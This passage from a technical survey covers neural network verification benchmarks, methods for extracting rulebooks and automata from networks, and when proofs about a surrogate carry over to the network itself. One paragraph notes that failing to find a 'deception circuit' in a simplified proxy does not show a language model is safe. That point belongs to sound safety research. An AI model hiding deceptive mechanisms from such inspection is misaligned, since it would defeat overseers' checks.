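| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together settled 319 problems, or 39%, within limits of seven minutes to two hours per problem. SABRE chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would tighten the final bound. This added 204 settled problems to the total, whereas choosing neurons at random added 116.

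Individual splits did better only on CIFAR-10. When the two pictures could differ by only 1/256, individual splits added 16 problems and SABRE added 5, but at 3/256 individual splits added 4 and SABRE added 8. SABRE's developers suggest that splitting on a difference helps little when the difference is small, especially in a network with many unstable neurons. They are considering combining both kinds of split.

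For the image networks, these results are "global" only within a small box around one picture. In the digit and CIFAR-10 problems, the box extends between 2 and 12 brightness levels, out of 256, in each direction. A proof covers every pair of pictures inside the box, which is more than local robustness requires, but it does not cover pictures of other things.

### Monotonicity

Some relational properties, such as monotonicity, need no modification. A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. Many useful functions have this property.

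N is monotone in both inputs. Neither of its two linear pieces, 2·x1 and x1 + x2, has a negative slope, and the pieces meet without a jump, so raising either input never lowers the output. The same test works for any ReLU network on a box of inputs, although a large network has too many linear pieces to examine one by one.

Monotonicity is useful in databases, some of which use a network to estimate how many records match a query. The estimate should not fall when the query becomes broader. The 2026 competition included a benchmark with such networks and others that choose the quality of streamed video. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool proved all 194 instances in this benchmark, which mixes monotonicity with limits on prediction error.

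Another benchmark required ACAS Xu networks to be monotone, and four tools refuted all 50 instances. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so it is unclear whether the violations matter. Aircraft advice may not need to be monotone. A third benchmark, for networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component, requires monotonicity only for changes to one chosen record.

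Until 2026, the competition's specification language could not express properties involving several runs of the same network. The new version can, which should make benchmarks for these properties easier to write. According to Athavale and colleagues, global robustness still has no standard benchmark, so the results for TwoSafe and SABRE are not directly comparable.

### Certificates for a whole state space

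Global properties that concern one input at a time do not require the extra computation of comparing runs. For the safety certificates in the cersyve benchmark, for example, the verifier must prove, for every state within fixed limits, that the set S contains only safe states and that the controller never lets the system leave S.

The condition about leaving S involves the current state and the next one, but the equations of motion determine the next state, so the verifier has to search only over the current one. The benchmark combines these equations, the controller and the certificate in a single network, so ordinary verifiers can handle the whole problem. The states have two to six dimensions, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled every instance within a combined time limit of about 20 minutes.

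A related benchmark concerns stability. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number V that falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, so the system eventually settles. The benchmark's network has 275 parameters and six inputs, and includes a learned model of a small drone's motion. The task in each instance is to prove that V falls from every state in a ring where V lies between two given values. Two tools settled all 80 instances, proving 68 and refuting 12, and no other tool proved any.

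These regional proofs can be combined in a way that local robustness proofs cannot. If V falls at every state in each of several rings, it falls everywhere in their union, so rings without gaps between them could cover the whole region of interest. The benchmark's rings are random, so its 68 proofs don't necessarily cover that region.

Verification can handle large networks when they have very few inputs. In another benchmark, the networks have two inputs, and the specification limits the output whenever both inputs are between −2 and 2. The networks have up to 67 million parameters, though many of their weights are zero, and several tools settled all 32 instances.

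No comparable guarantee over all possible images exists for a photograph classifier. Local proofs exist for networks as large as VGG16, while the largest network with a TwoSafe proof has 500 ReLUs. Faster tools would not fully solve the problem, because almost every combination of colour values looks like static, and a guarantee over all inputs would have to cover static as well as photographs.

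## How rulebooks are extracted from networks

A rulebook usually gives an answer for every possible input, including untested ones. Most extraction methods, however, learn the rules from a sample of the network's answers. These methods can check that the rules match the network on that sample, but elsewhere the rules are a generalisation that may be wrong.

### The forms a rule can take

Wurm distinguishes three main forms of condition.

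- **Conditions on single inputs**, such as x1 > 1/2.
- **Conditions on weighted sums**, such as x1 + x2 > 1.
- **"M of N" conditions**, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions do. For example, "2 of {a, not b, c}" means "(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)". A single "5 of 10" condition does the work of 252 ordinary rules.

The form limits how closely a rulebook can follow a network. With a weighted sum, three rules describe the small network N exactly:

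- If x1 > 1/2, the input is high.
- If x1 + x2 > 1, the input is high.
- Otherwise, the input is not high.

Conditions on single inputs can only approximate the slanted edge x1 + x2 = 1 with a staircase. The rulebook R has no steps and agrees with N on 87.5% of the square. Adding the rule "if x2 > 3/4, the input is high" raises this to 93.75%. With k equal steps, the fidelity is 1 − 1/(16k), so ten steps give 99.4%, 63 give 99.9%, and no finite number gives 100%.

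### Querying the network as a black box

The simplest way to extract rules is to run the network on many inputs and fit a decision tree to its answers. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a well-known method of this kind, called TREPAN. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training examples and use its answers as their labels.
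2. Choose the leaf of the tree with the most to gain from a split. Its score is the share of inputs that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. Generate more inputs that reach this leaf and run the network on them, until there are at least 1,000 examples to learn from.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then try to improve it by building it up into an "M of N" condition.
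5. Stop splitting a leaf once the network almost always gives the same answer there, and stop altogether when the tree has 15 splits.

Suppose the first split for N is x1 > 1/2. Every input that passes this test is high, so that leaf scores zero. Half of all inputs reach the other leaf, and a quarter of those are high. If that leaf is labelled "not high", it scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so TREPAN splits it next.

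The extra queries in step 3 are TREPAN's main advantage over an ordinary decision-tree learner, which has fewer examples to learn from as the tree grows. On a task of recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN needed ten splits where a standard tree learner needed 155, and it was slightly more accurate.

Steps 3 and 5 also introduce errors. TREPAN draws the value of each input separately, so its samples don't reflect how the inputs normally occur together. A region that the samples miss has no influence on the tree. TREPAN also accepts a leaf once it estimates, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer, so the network may treat the remaining few per cent differently. The size limit can end the process even where the tree is known to be wrong.

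In the original tests, on four data sets and networks with at most one hidden layer, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%.

### Reading rules layer by layer

The other main route also uses the values of the hidden neurons. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, extended an earlier method for one hidden layer to networks with several:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the value of every neuron.
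2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. It might contain the rule "if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, class A".
3. Turn each condition, such as h2 > 0.5, into a yes-or-no question, and fit a new tree that answers it from the layer before.
4. Repeat this until all the conditions concern the network's inputs.
5. Substitute the rules into one another and delete any that contradict themselves, such as a rule that requires both x1 < 0.1 and x1 > 0.2.

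Rules extracted by looking inside the network are still approximate. N is high when h1 + h2 > 1, but each condition in the first tree concerns only one neuron. The tree might produce the rules "if h1 > 1, high" and "if h2 > 1/2, high". Both are true of N, but together they miss one sixteenth of the square, including the input (0.6, 0.3), where h1 is 0.9, h2 is 0.3 and the output is 1.2. The next tree has to translate h1 > 1 into conditions on x1 and x2, which again requires a staircase because h1 = x1 + x2. Every further layer adds another approximation.

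Substitution can also make the rulebook very large. If a rule has three conditions and each takes ten rules from the layer before to express, substitution produces 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules. In tests by Zilke and colleagues, 65 of 141 runs exceeded the limits of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours.

One remedy is to prune inputs that the network can do without. Zilke and colleagues allowed pruning to lower the network's accuracy by up to 5% or 10%. Pruning made the rules much shorter, and DeepRED could not process a network for handwritten digits without it. However, the rules then ignore inputs that still affect the original network. At the 10% setting, fidelity fell sharply for the digit network but improved on an artificial task.

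DeepRED did best on a network that determines whether the number of ones among eight binary inputs is odd. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that matched the network on all 256, so they were equivalent to it. A decision tree fitted only to the network's outputs did no better than chance on the other 106. The extracted rulebook had 128 rules with eight conditions each.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication of rules. ECLAIRE treats the whole "if" part of a hidden-layer rule as one yes-or-no question and fits a tree that predicts the answer directly from the network's inputs. If one hidden-layer rule translates into 10 input rules and another into 20, the total is 30. ECLAIRE does this for every hidden layer and pools the resulting rules.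 It takes a vote when several rules apply to an input and assigns a default label when none applies.

The length of the rulebook depends heavily on the minimum number of examples a tree node must contain before it can split. A high minimum produces fewer rules, but they miss small regions where the network behaves differently. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to tune this minimum separately for each task.

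### Automata from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read sequences of any length, so a finite automaton suits them better than rules about a fixed list of inputs. The automaton changes state as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence based on the state it ends in.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use an algorithm from 1987 called L*. It can learn an automaton exactly if it gets correct answers to two kinds of question:

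- **Membership:** does the network accept this string?
- **Equivalence:** does this automaton agree with the network on every string? If not, on which string do they differ?

Running the network shows whether it accepts a given string. Checking whether it is equivalent to a given automaton is much harder. If the automaton rejects everything, the check amounts to deciding whether the network accepts any string at all. By Bollig's result, this is undecidable for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic.

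Weiss and colleagues therefore compare the L* automaton with a second automaton, built from the network's memory. They divide the possible contents of the memory, which are lists of numbers, into regions and treat each region as a state. The method then runs as follows:

1. L* proposes an automaton.
2. A program explores both automata in parallel, looking for a string on which they disagree.
3. The network settles the disagreement. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and proposes a larger automaton.
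4. If the second automaton is wrong, one of its regions contains memory contents that the network treats differently, so the program splits that region.
5. The process ends when the two automata agree on every string or time runs out.

Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network. In 36 of 54 experiments on small random languages, the method recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one experiment, it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

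The counterexamples are more dependable, because the program has run the network on each one. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

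The method did not produce a good rulebook for this network. The last complete automaton that L* proposed had 134 states, and its answers on the training strings were close to random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. Another network, trained to recognise balanced parentheses, also classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

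### What comparisons have found

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared extraction methods on six tasks, measuring fidelity on examples not used for extraction. The black-box method they tested was an ordinary decision tree fitted to the network's outputs, and they used an updated version of DeepRED.

| Task | Black-box tree | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial "exclusive or" | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules |
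| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0%, 22 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3%, 13 rules | 89.3%, 599 rules | 89.4%, 30 rules |
| Telescope signals | 85.4%, 58 rules | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules |
| Particle detection | 94.1%, 151 rules | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules |
| Letter recognition | 60.3%, 468 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules |

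ECLAIRE clearly improved on DeepRED. Its advantage over the black-box tree was large only on the artificial task, where a tree learner cannot easily find the pattern. On four of the other five tasks, it gained at most two percentage points over the tree and used about two to ten times as many rules. On the fifth, letters, it did worse than the tree. A variant that also fitted rules directly to the inputs agreed with the network on 64.7% of the letters test examples. The networks were small, with at most 248 hidden neurons.

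High scores can also mean little when one answer is very common. In the tumour-type data, 91.3% of the samples belong to one class, so a rulebook that always predicted that class would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's, which was right 88.9% of the time.

In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) compared six extractors on eight public data sets. Their own method, also called CORTEX, is a decision tree that gives extra weight to rare classes. The table shows the lowest and highest data-set averages, each taken over 100 runs, for networks with two hidden layers.

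| Extractor | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 100% | 16–175 | 4.6–9.8 |
| CORTEX | 83.6–99.9% | 10–53 | 3.6–9.4 |
| C4.5-PANE | 79.4–100% | 205–1,618 | 9.0–12.8 |
| TREPAN | 40.9–98.8% | 1,505–1,530 | 18.9–19.3 |
| RxREN | 11.1–62.8% | 2–8 | 1.1–10.8 |
| REFNE | 0–65.1% | 0–6,308 | 0–2.9 |

Kopanja and colleagues measured fidelity on the same test data they used to fit the rules, so the ordinary tree's perfect scores do not show that it is equivalent to the network. A tree that keeps splitting can memorise any finite sample, so it could score 100% on any such sample from N, even though no finite tree whose conditions each test a single input matches N everywhere.

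The rule counts for TREPAN also look wrong. They are almost identical for eight very different data sets, with a standard deviation of about 885 each time, as would happen if the program had kept a running total across runs. REFNE allows at most three conditions per rule, and its rules often cover only a small part of the data. On one data set, it produced no rules.

Extracted rules can have high fidelity to a network and still have low accuracy. On abalone, a data set with 29 classes, CORTEX's rules matched the network's predictions on 84.1% of examples but were correct on only 26.5%, because the network was correct on 26.7%.

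Some papers mistakenly infer fidelity from accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which describes a recent layer-based method, treats similar accuracy as evidence of high fidelity. In its best case, the network was right 96.3% of the time and the rules 94%. If both figures come from the same examples, fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%, depending on how much the network's mistakes overlap with the rules' mistakes.

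In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) review 273 studies, 79 of them on extraction, and find that researchers evaluate symbolic explanations in many ways. They also report that work on extraction has levelled off since 2020, while research on systems with built-in symbolic parts has grown.

### Short rulebooks and faithful ones

Every ReLU network has an exact rulebook that uses conditions on weighted sums, with one set of rules for each combination of phases. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which proposes networks that people can read directly as formulas, therefore goes too far as a general claim when it argues that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". The obstacle is the rulebook's length, because a network with 300 ReLUs could need up to 2^300 sets of rules.

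In practice, people extract rules to read them, so they accept some disagreement with the network for a shorter rulebook. The comparison by Kopanja and colleagues shows both extremes of this trade-off. RxREN produced the fewest rules but had poor fidelity, while the ordinary tree matched every example but needed more rules than CORTEX on every data set.

A longer rulebook can still be less faithful than a shorter one. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two extractors for networks that classify the items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On one data set, the new method reached 99.9% fidelity with 31 rules, while an existing method reached 69.7% with 153. The trade-off between length and fidelity applies to the best rulebook of each length, and many methods produce rulebooks that are much less faithful than that.

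The number of rules can also understate a rulebook's complexity, because each rule can itself be complex. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules with conditions on weighted sums, which can follow slanted boundaries but are harder to read. It first trains a small network to imitate a larger one, then extracts rules from the small network. A rule normally has to be right about at least 85% of the training examples it covers, and each weighted sum keeps only its seven largest weights. On an income-prediction task, 29 to 85 rules covered between 77.6% and 95.8% of the test examples, and a small decision tree handled the rest. The complete system was 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the small network. It is also two steps removed from the larger network, so high fidelity to the small network would not be enough to show that it describes the larger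 one.

A rulebook can classify more accurately than the network it was extracted from because it does not imitate the network perfectly. *NeuroRule* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find short rules that imitate a network. The rules were usually slightly less accurate than the network on familiar kinds of medical data, but they were more accurate on data unlike the training set, so they must have disagreed with the network on some of those cases. The added accuracy is useful to someone who plans to replace the network with the rules, but the disagreement makes the rules a worse guide to the network where its behaviour is hardest to predict.

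### Transformers and language models

For language models, researchers have so far extracted rules for small internal parts or narrow tasks, such as Somani's program for closing quotation marks. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied the attention heads of GPT-2. They described each head's output in terms of "features", which are patterns of internal values that tend to appear with particular kinds of text. The rules predict when a feature will be active, and take three forms:

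- **Skip-gram rules:** a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- **Absence rules:** "Montreal" followed later by "speaks" suppresses "English".
- **Counting rules:** the effect depends on whether one pattern occurs more often than another.

The method derives skip-gram rules from the model's weights. For each output feature, it takes 10,000 pairs of input features and calculates how strongly each pair attracts the head's attention and how much the earlier feature then raises the output. It ranks the pairs by their weights, or by their estimated importance on a small set of texts, and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The rules predict that the output feature is active if any of these pairs occurs in the text.

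Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the results were still worse. Absence rules were common even in the first layer, where they appeared in more than a quarter of the features. People who look only at texts that activate a feature can easily miss these rules.

For each feature, the test used the 100 passages that activated the feature most strongly and 100 that did not activate it at all. This made the test fairly lenient, because it left out passages with weak activation, where a yes-or-no rule would probably do worst.

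*Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a black-box approach from 2024, in which Zhang and others (not the team behind CROWN) approximated how a transformer's state changes as it generates text and converted the result into a finite automaton.

A rulebook for a complete language model would have to be far larger than any of these. GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, each with many features, and about 100 rules describe only one feature of one head. Those rules also predict internal activity rather than the text the model writes, which depends on how all the heads and the layers between them interact.

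## When a proof about the rulebook holds for the network

Suppose someone extracts a rulebook from a network, proves that the rulebook is safe and concludes that the network is safe too. The argument runs as follows:

1. R is a rulebook extracted from the network N.
2. R satisfies the property P.
3. Therefore, N satisfies P.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise establishes where R came from but not whether R and N give the same answers. For the small network, R is the rule "high exactly when x1 > 1/2". R meets the requirement that no input with x1 ≤ 1/2 is high, but N violates it by classifying (0.4, 0.9) as high, so both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

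Higher fidelity does not fix the argument. The ten-step staircase described earlier agrees with N on 99.4% of the square, but it is wrong on two small triangles at each step. In one triangle of each pair, the staircase gives "not high" where N is high.

A program can score perfectly on a sample and still differ from the network on other inputs. Somani's program for closing quotation marks had a perfect score, but the solver refuted it. A second program, for brackets, also scored perfectly, and the solver proved that it gave the same answers as its stand-in network on every input in a bounded set.

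People who study the internal workings of language models face the same problem, because they often replace part of a model with a more readable proxy and look for worrying mechanisms there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, says that a failed search for a "deception circuit" in the proxy shows only that nobody found one there, so it doesn't establish that the model is safe. It adds that the proxy may contain mechanisms that the original lacks.

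A valid argument needs another premise, one that links R to N. Four candidates support conclusions of very different strength.

| Linking premise | What carries over to N | Example for the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: the answers agree on every input | Every property of the answers | High exactly when x1 > 1/2 or x1 + x2 > 1 |
| Containment: N always gives an answer that the rulebook permits | Limits on what N may answer | Not high if both inputs are at most 1/2; otherwise either answer |
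| Error bound: the outputs never differ by more than η | Properties that hold with a margin of η | The formula 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.25, with η = 0.25 |
| Sampled fidelity: the answers agree on random inputs | A limit on how often N breaks the property | R, with a fidelity of 87.5% |

### Equivalence

The rulebook "high exactly when x1 > 1/2 or x1 + x2 > 1" gives the same answer as N everywhere on the square. Any proof about the rulebook's answers, including a proof of a relational property, therefore also holds for N's answers. A counterexample for the rulebook is also a counterexample for N. For example, swapping the inputs (0.6, 0.3) changes both answers from "high" to "not high".

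Equivalence between the rulebook and the network covers only the kinds of answers that both give. This rulebook gives only labels, so a proof about it cannot establish that N never exceeds 2. For example, the network 10·N − 9 exceeds 1 exactly when N does, so it gives the same labels and matches the same rulebook, but its output reaches 11.

Equivalence is also guaranteed only on the domain where it has been proved. Somani's rebuilt quotation-mark circuit fails on an input that the solver found outside the list of verified prompts.

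Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish "empirical surrogates", which have to match a model only on a finite set of inputs, from "faithful surrogates", which match it everywhere. Faithful surrogates exist for some models usually treated as black boxes. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees, and an algorithm from 2020 can turn any forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every input.

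Vidal and Ferry also describe a compromise in which the rulebook must give the same answers as the network only on plausible inputs, such as those close to the training data. A rulebook for photographs, for example, would not have to match the network on static. A proof about the rulebook would then hold for the network only on plausible inputs, and someone would have to define precisely which inputs those are.

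### Containment

A rulebook can be useful without matching the network if it permits more than one answer. Consider a cautious rulebook, C:

- If both inputs are at most 1/2, the input is not high.
- Otherwise, the input may be high or not high.

The first rule is true of N, because x1 + max(x1, x2) is at most 1 whenever the rule applies. The second rule excludes nothing, so N always gives an answer that C permits. This makes C an over-approximation of N, written as rules. If every answer that C permits satisfies P, then N satisfies P too.

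Suppose a user needs a single answer from C and reads "may be high" as "high". C then agrees with N on 87.5% of the square, as R does. But C errs only by giving "high" where N does not, whereas R errs only in the other direction. A proof that C never gives "high" in some region therefore holds for N, while the same proof about R might not. The two rulebooks have the same fidelity because fidelity counts errors without regard to their direction.

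Containment can also make part of a rulebook usable in proofs about N. In Wurm's terms, a rule applies to N if it holds for every input. If all the rules used in a proof apply to N, so does the proof's conclusion. R's first rule, that inputs with x1 > 1/2 are high, applies because N is never less than 2·x1. So every input with x1 > 0.6 is high, even though R's other rule is false.

The same logic works when the stand-in is a network. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons in a way that can raise the output but never lower it. In N, both hidden neurons push the output up. Merging them means taking the larger of the two weights for each input and adding the output weights, which gives

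2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

On the square, the merged network's output is never less than N's. It is at most 1 whenever x1 + x2 ≤ 1/2, so N is not high there either. At (1, 1), the merged network outputs 4 and N outputs 2. This point is a spurious counterexample to the limit of 2.2, because the merged network exceeds the limit there but N does not. When the method of Elboher and colleagues produces a spurious counterexample, it splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

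Several kinds of conclusion do not carry over by containment:

- **That something can happen.** C permits "high" at (0.4, 0.55), but N outputs 0.95 there.
- **Relational properties.** If a user reads "may be high" as "high", swapping the inputs never changes C's answer, but it does change N's at (0.6, 0.3). Programmers meet the same limit when they replace a component with one whose behaviour stays within the old one's. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) notes that such replacements do not generally preserve hyperproperties. A relational proof does carry over if it covers every combination of answers that the rulebook permits.
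- **That something eventually happens.** *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) explains that containment preserves safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens, but not liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. A robot that stops halfway has made no forbidden move, but it never arrives.

### A proved error bound

A stand-in that outputs numbers instead of labels can support a proof about the network even if it is wrong on every input, provided the error has a known bound. Suppose |N(x) − S(x)| ≤ η for every input x in the domain, where N is the network and S is the stand-in. If S never exceeds c − η, then N never exceeds c.

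The small network has a simple stand-in of this kind. Since max(x1, x2) is the average of the two inputs plus half their distance apart,

N = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·|x1 − x2|.

The last term lies between 0 and 0.5. Replacing it with 0.25 gives S = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.25, which is always within 0.25 of N. An input is therefore certainly high if S is above 1.25 and certainly not high if S is at most 0.75. These two tests settle two thirds of the square. In the band between them, S is too imprecise to decide.

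Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, applied this premise to 27 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They replaced each with a much smaller network of two layers of ten neurons. They calculated a bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs, enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by that amount, and checked one safety property on the small network.

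The proofs about the rulebooks also held for 18 of the 27 networks. The other nine checks were inconclusive, and verifying those networks directly showed that six were safe and three were unsafe. Whether the proof held for a safe network depended on the size of the error bound, which was at most 0.0254 for the 18 successes and at least 0.0369 for the six failures. The bounds for the three unsafe networks were all below 0.007, but a sound method could not have given them a more favourable verdict than "uncertain".

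Control engineers use the same premise for systems that run over time. *ReachNN* (2019) replaces a neural controller with a polynomial, estimates a bound on the error, and includes that bound when calculating which states the system could reach.

An error bound can support relational conclusions if they leave enough margin for the error. If S differs by at most d between two inputs, N differs by at most d + 2η, since each of the two outputs can be off by η. A classifier also assigns the same label as its stand-in if the stand-in's top score exceeds every other score by more than 2η. The error bound alone doesn't establish monotonicity. S rises whenever x1 rises, but a small enough step raises it by less than the possible error, so a different network within 0.25 of S could fall as x1 rises. N is monotone, but showing this takes a separate proof.

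All of this requires an error bound that holds for every input. The largest error seen in a test is not such a bound, because an untested input could produce a larger error.

### Agreement on a sample

Most extracted rulebooks come with a fidelity score but no proof that links them to the network. Wurm notes that "fidelity" in the literature often refers to agreement with training data, so the score may not measure agreement with the network. A score measured against the network itself supports only a statistical conclusion.

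Suppose R and N disagree on a share p of all inputs. The probability that they agree on n independent random inputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all n test inputs agree, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true share of disagreements is below about 3/n. A thousand agreements give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes three million agreements.

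Small samples are weak evidence by this standard. The ten-step staircase is wrong on one input in 160, yet it would pass a test of 100 random inputs more than half the time. Finding an error with 95% probability would take about 480 random inputs.

If R satisfies P everywhere, N can violate P only where the two disagree, so a low disagreement rate p limits the violations to at most a share p of inputs. That may be good enough for a film recommendation. R reaches this limit, since it disagrees with N on an eighth of the square and N violates P at every input there.

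The limit of 3/n holds only for inputs that played no part in building the rulebook. In Somani's search for small circuits in a GPT-2-sized model, one circuit for choosing a closing bracket was right on all 256 prompts used to select it. If those prompts had been new, the limit would have been 1.2%, but the circuit made nine mistakes on 256 new prompts, or 3.5%. A circuit selected on 512 prompts missed one of 256 new ones. The next search used 768 prompts and found a bracket circuit that was right on all 512 new prompts, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

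Future inputs must also come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If the network later receives only inputs with x1 ≤ 1/2 and x2 > 1/2, R's fidelity falls from 87.5% to 50%. In general, if no input becomes more than k times as likely as before, the rate of disagreement grows by at most a factor of k. In this example k is 4, and the rate rises by the full factor of 4, from 12.5% to 50%. There is no such limit when an attacker can choose the input, because the attacker can submit a single point of disagreement every time.

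Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how distribution shift affects simplified transformers. They trained small models on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the attention mechanism and compared the simplified models' predictions with those of the original models.

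One simplification reduced the vectors that determine attention to as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket patterns, almost 100% of the predictions stayed the same. On new patterns, the original model was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. Another simplification let the model attend to only one earlier position at a time. It matched the original well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate. Anyone who relied on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy, which is more dangerous in a safety argument than underestimating it. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

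### Must an explanation be wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) draws a more sweeping conclusion from the gap between a model and its explanation: "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched the original model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation matches on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the rest. Because users do not know which inputs those are, they cannot trust the explanation on any input.

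Rudin adds that an explanation can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race could imitate one that uses only those two. Similarly, if every input in the data had x1 = x2, the rule "high exactly when x2 > 1/2" would match the small network N perfectly on the data, although N gives more weight to x1.

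The word "must" is too strong as a mathematical claim. The exact rulebook for N has two conditions and is never wrong, and neither is the single tree that reproduces a random forest. Rudin anticipates this objection and says that the original model would then be interpretable. That is fair for N, but the exact tree for a large forest may be far too big for anyone to read. A computer could still check a property of that tree, because a proof does not require the rules to be short.

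An explanation can also avoid error by leaving things out. C contains no false claims about N, but it gives no useful information about three quarters of the square. Part of Rudin's argument still holds, because a short rulebook for a truly complicated network must either be wrong somewhere or leave something out. For a proof, omission is much better than error.

Defenders of approximate explanations mostly reply that explanations have other uses. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists used an AI system to find lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. The paper argues that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, and that doctors rely on these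 explanations anyway. It also acknowledges that in some other studies explanations made people trust a system too much or perform worse.

This is a good reason to show explanations to a radiologist who can overrule the system. It does not support the transfer argument, because an aid that improves decisions on average can be wrong in any particular case.

Approximate rules are also useful for debugging and audit, because they suggest where to look. An auditor who reads R could use a verifier to check whether any input with x1 ≤ 1/2 is high, and would get a real counterexample. The verifier checks the network itself, so an error in the rulebook only wastes some effort. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, accept this use for debugging but consider an approximate explanation legally insufficient where the stakes are high.

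Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. A proof about those rules needs no linking premise, because the rules make the decisions. *No silver bullet* argues that even interpretable models need computed explanations, because the conditions a person reads off a decision tree can include many that made no difference to the answer. Those extra conditions make the tree harder to understand, but they do not weaken a proof about its behaviour.

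Another reply is that all engineering verifies models. Engineers calculate with equations that leave out rust and uneven welds, rather than proving theorems about the steel bridge itself, and most bridges stand. Proofs about networks also rely on models, as the rounding errors described earlier show.

Bridge engineers, however, test the steel to find out how far it departs from their equations, and they build the bridge to carry more than the expected load. Estimating an error and leaving a margin for it is the third linking premise in practical form. The comparison therefore supports using a rulebook when its link to the network has been measured and there is a margin for error, but not merely because the rulebook came from the network. There is also less excuse for leaving the link unproved, since a network's weights are known exactly and the properties of a bridge's materials are not.

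### Faithful to the network, wrong about the world

The abalone rules described earlier were inaccurate because their network was inaccurate, but a stand-in can also match a network closely and still be much less accurate than it. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear formulas to the outputs of networks that predict quantities. The scores below are R² values, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

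On medical insurance cost data, the formula matched the network with a score of 0.92. The network scored 0.87 at predicting the real costs, while the formula scored 0.67. A linear formula fitted directly to the real costs scored 0.78, so it predicted them better than the formula that imitated the network.

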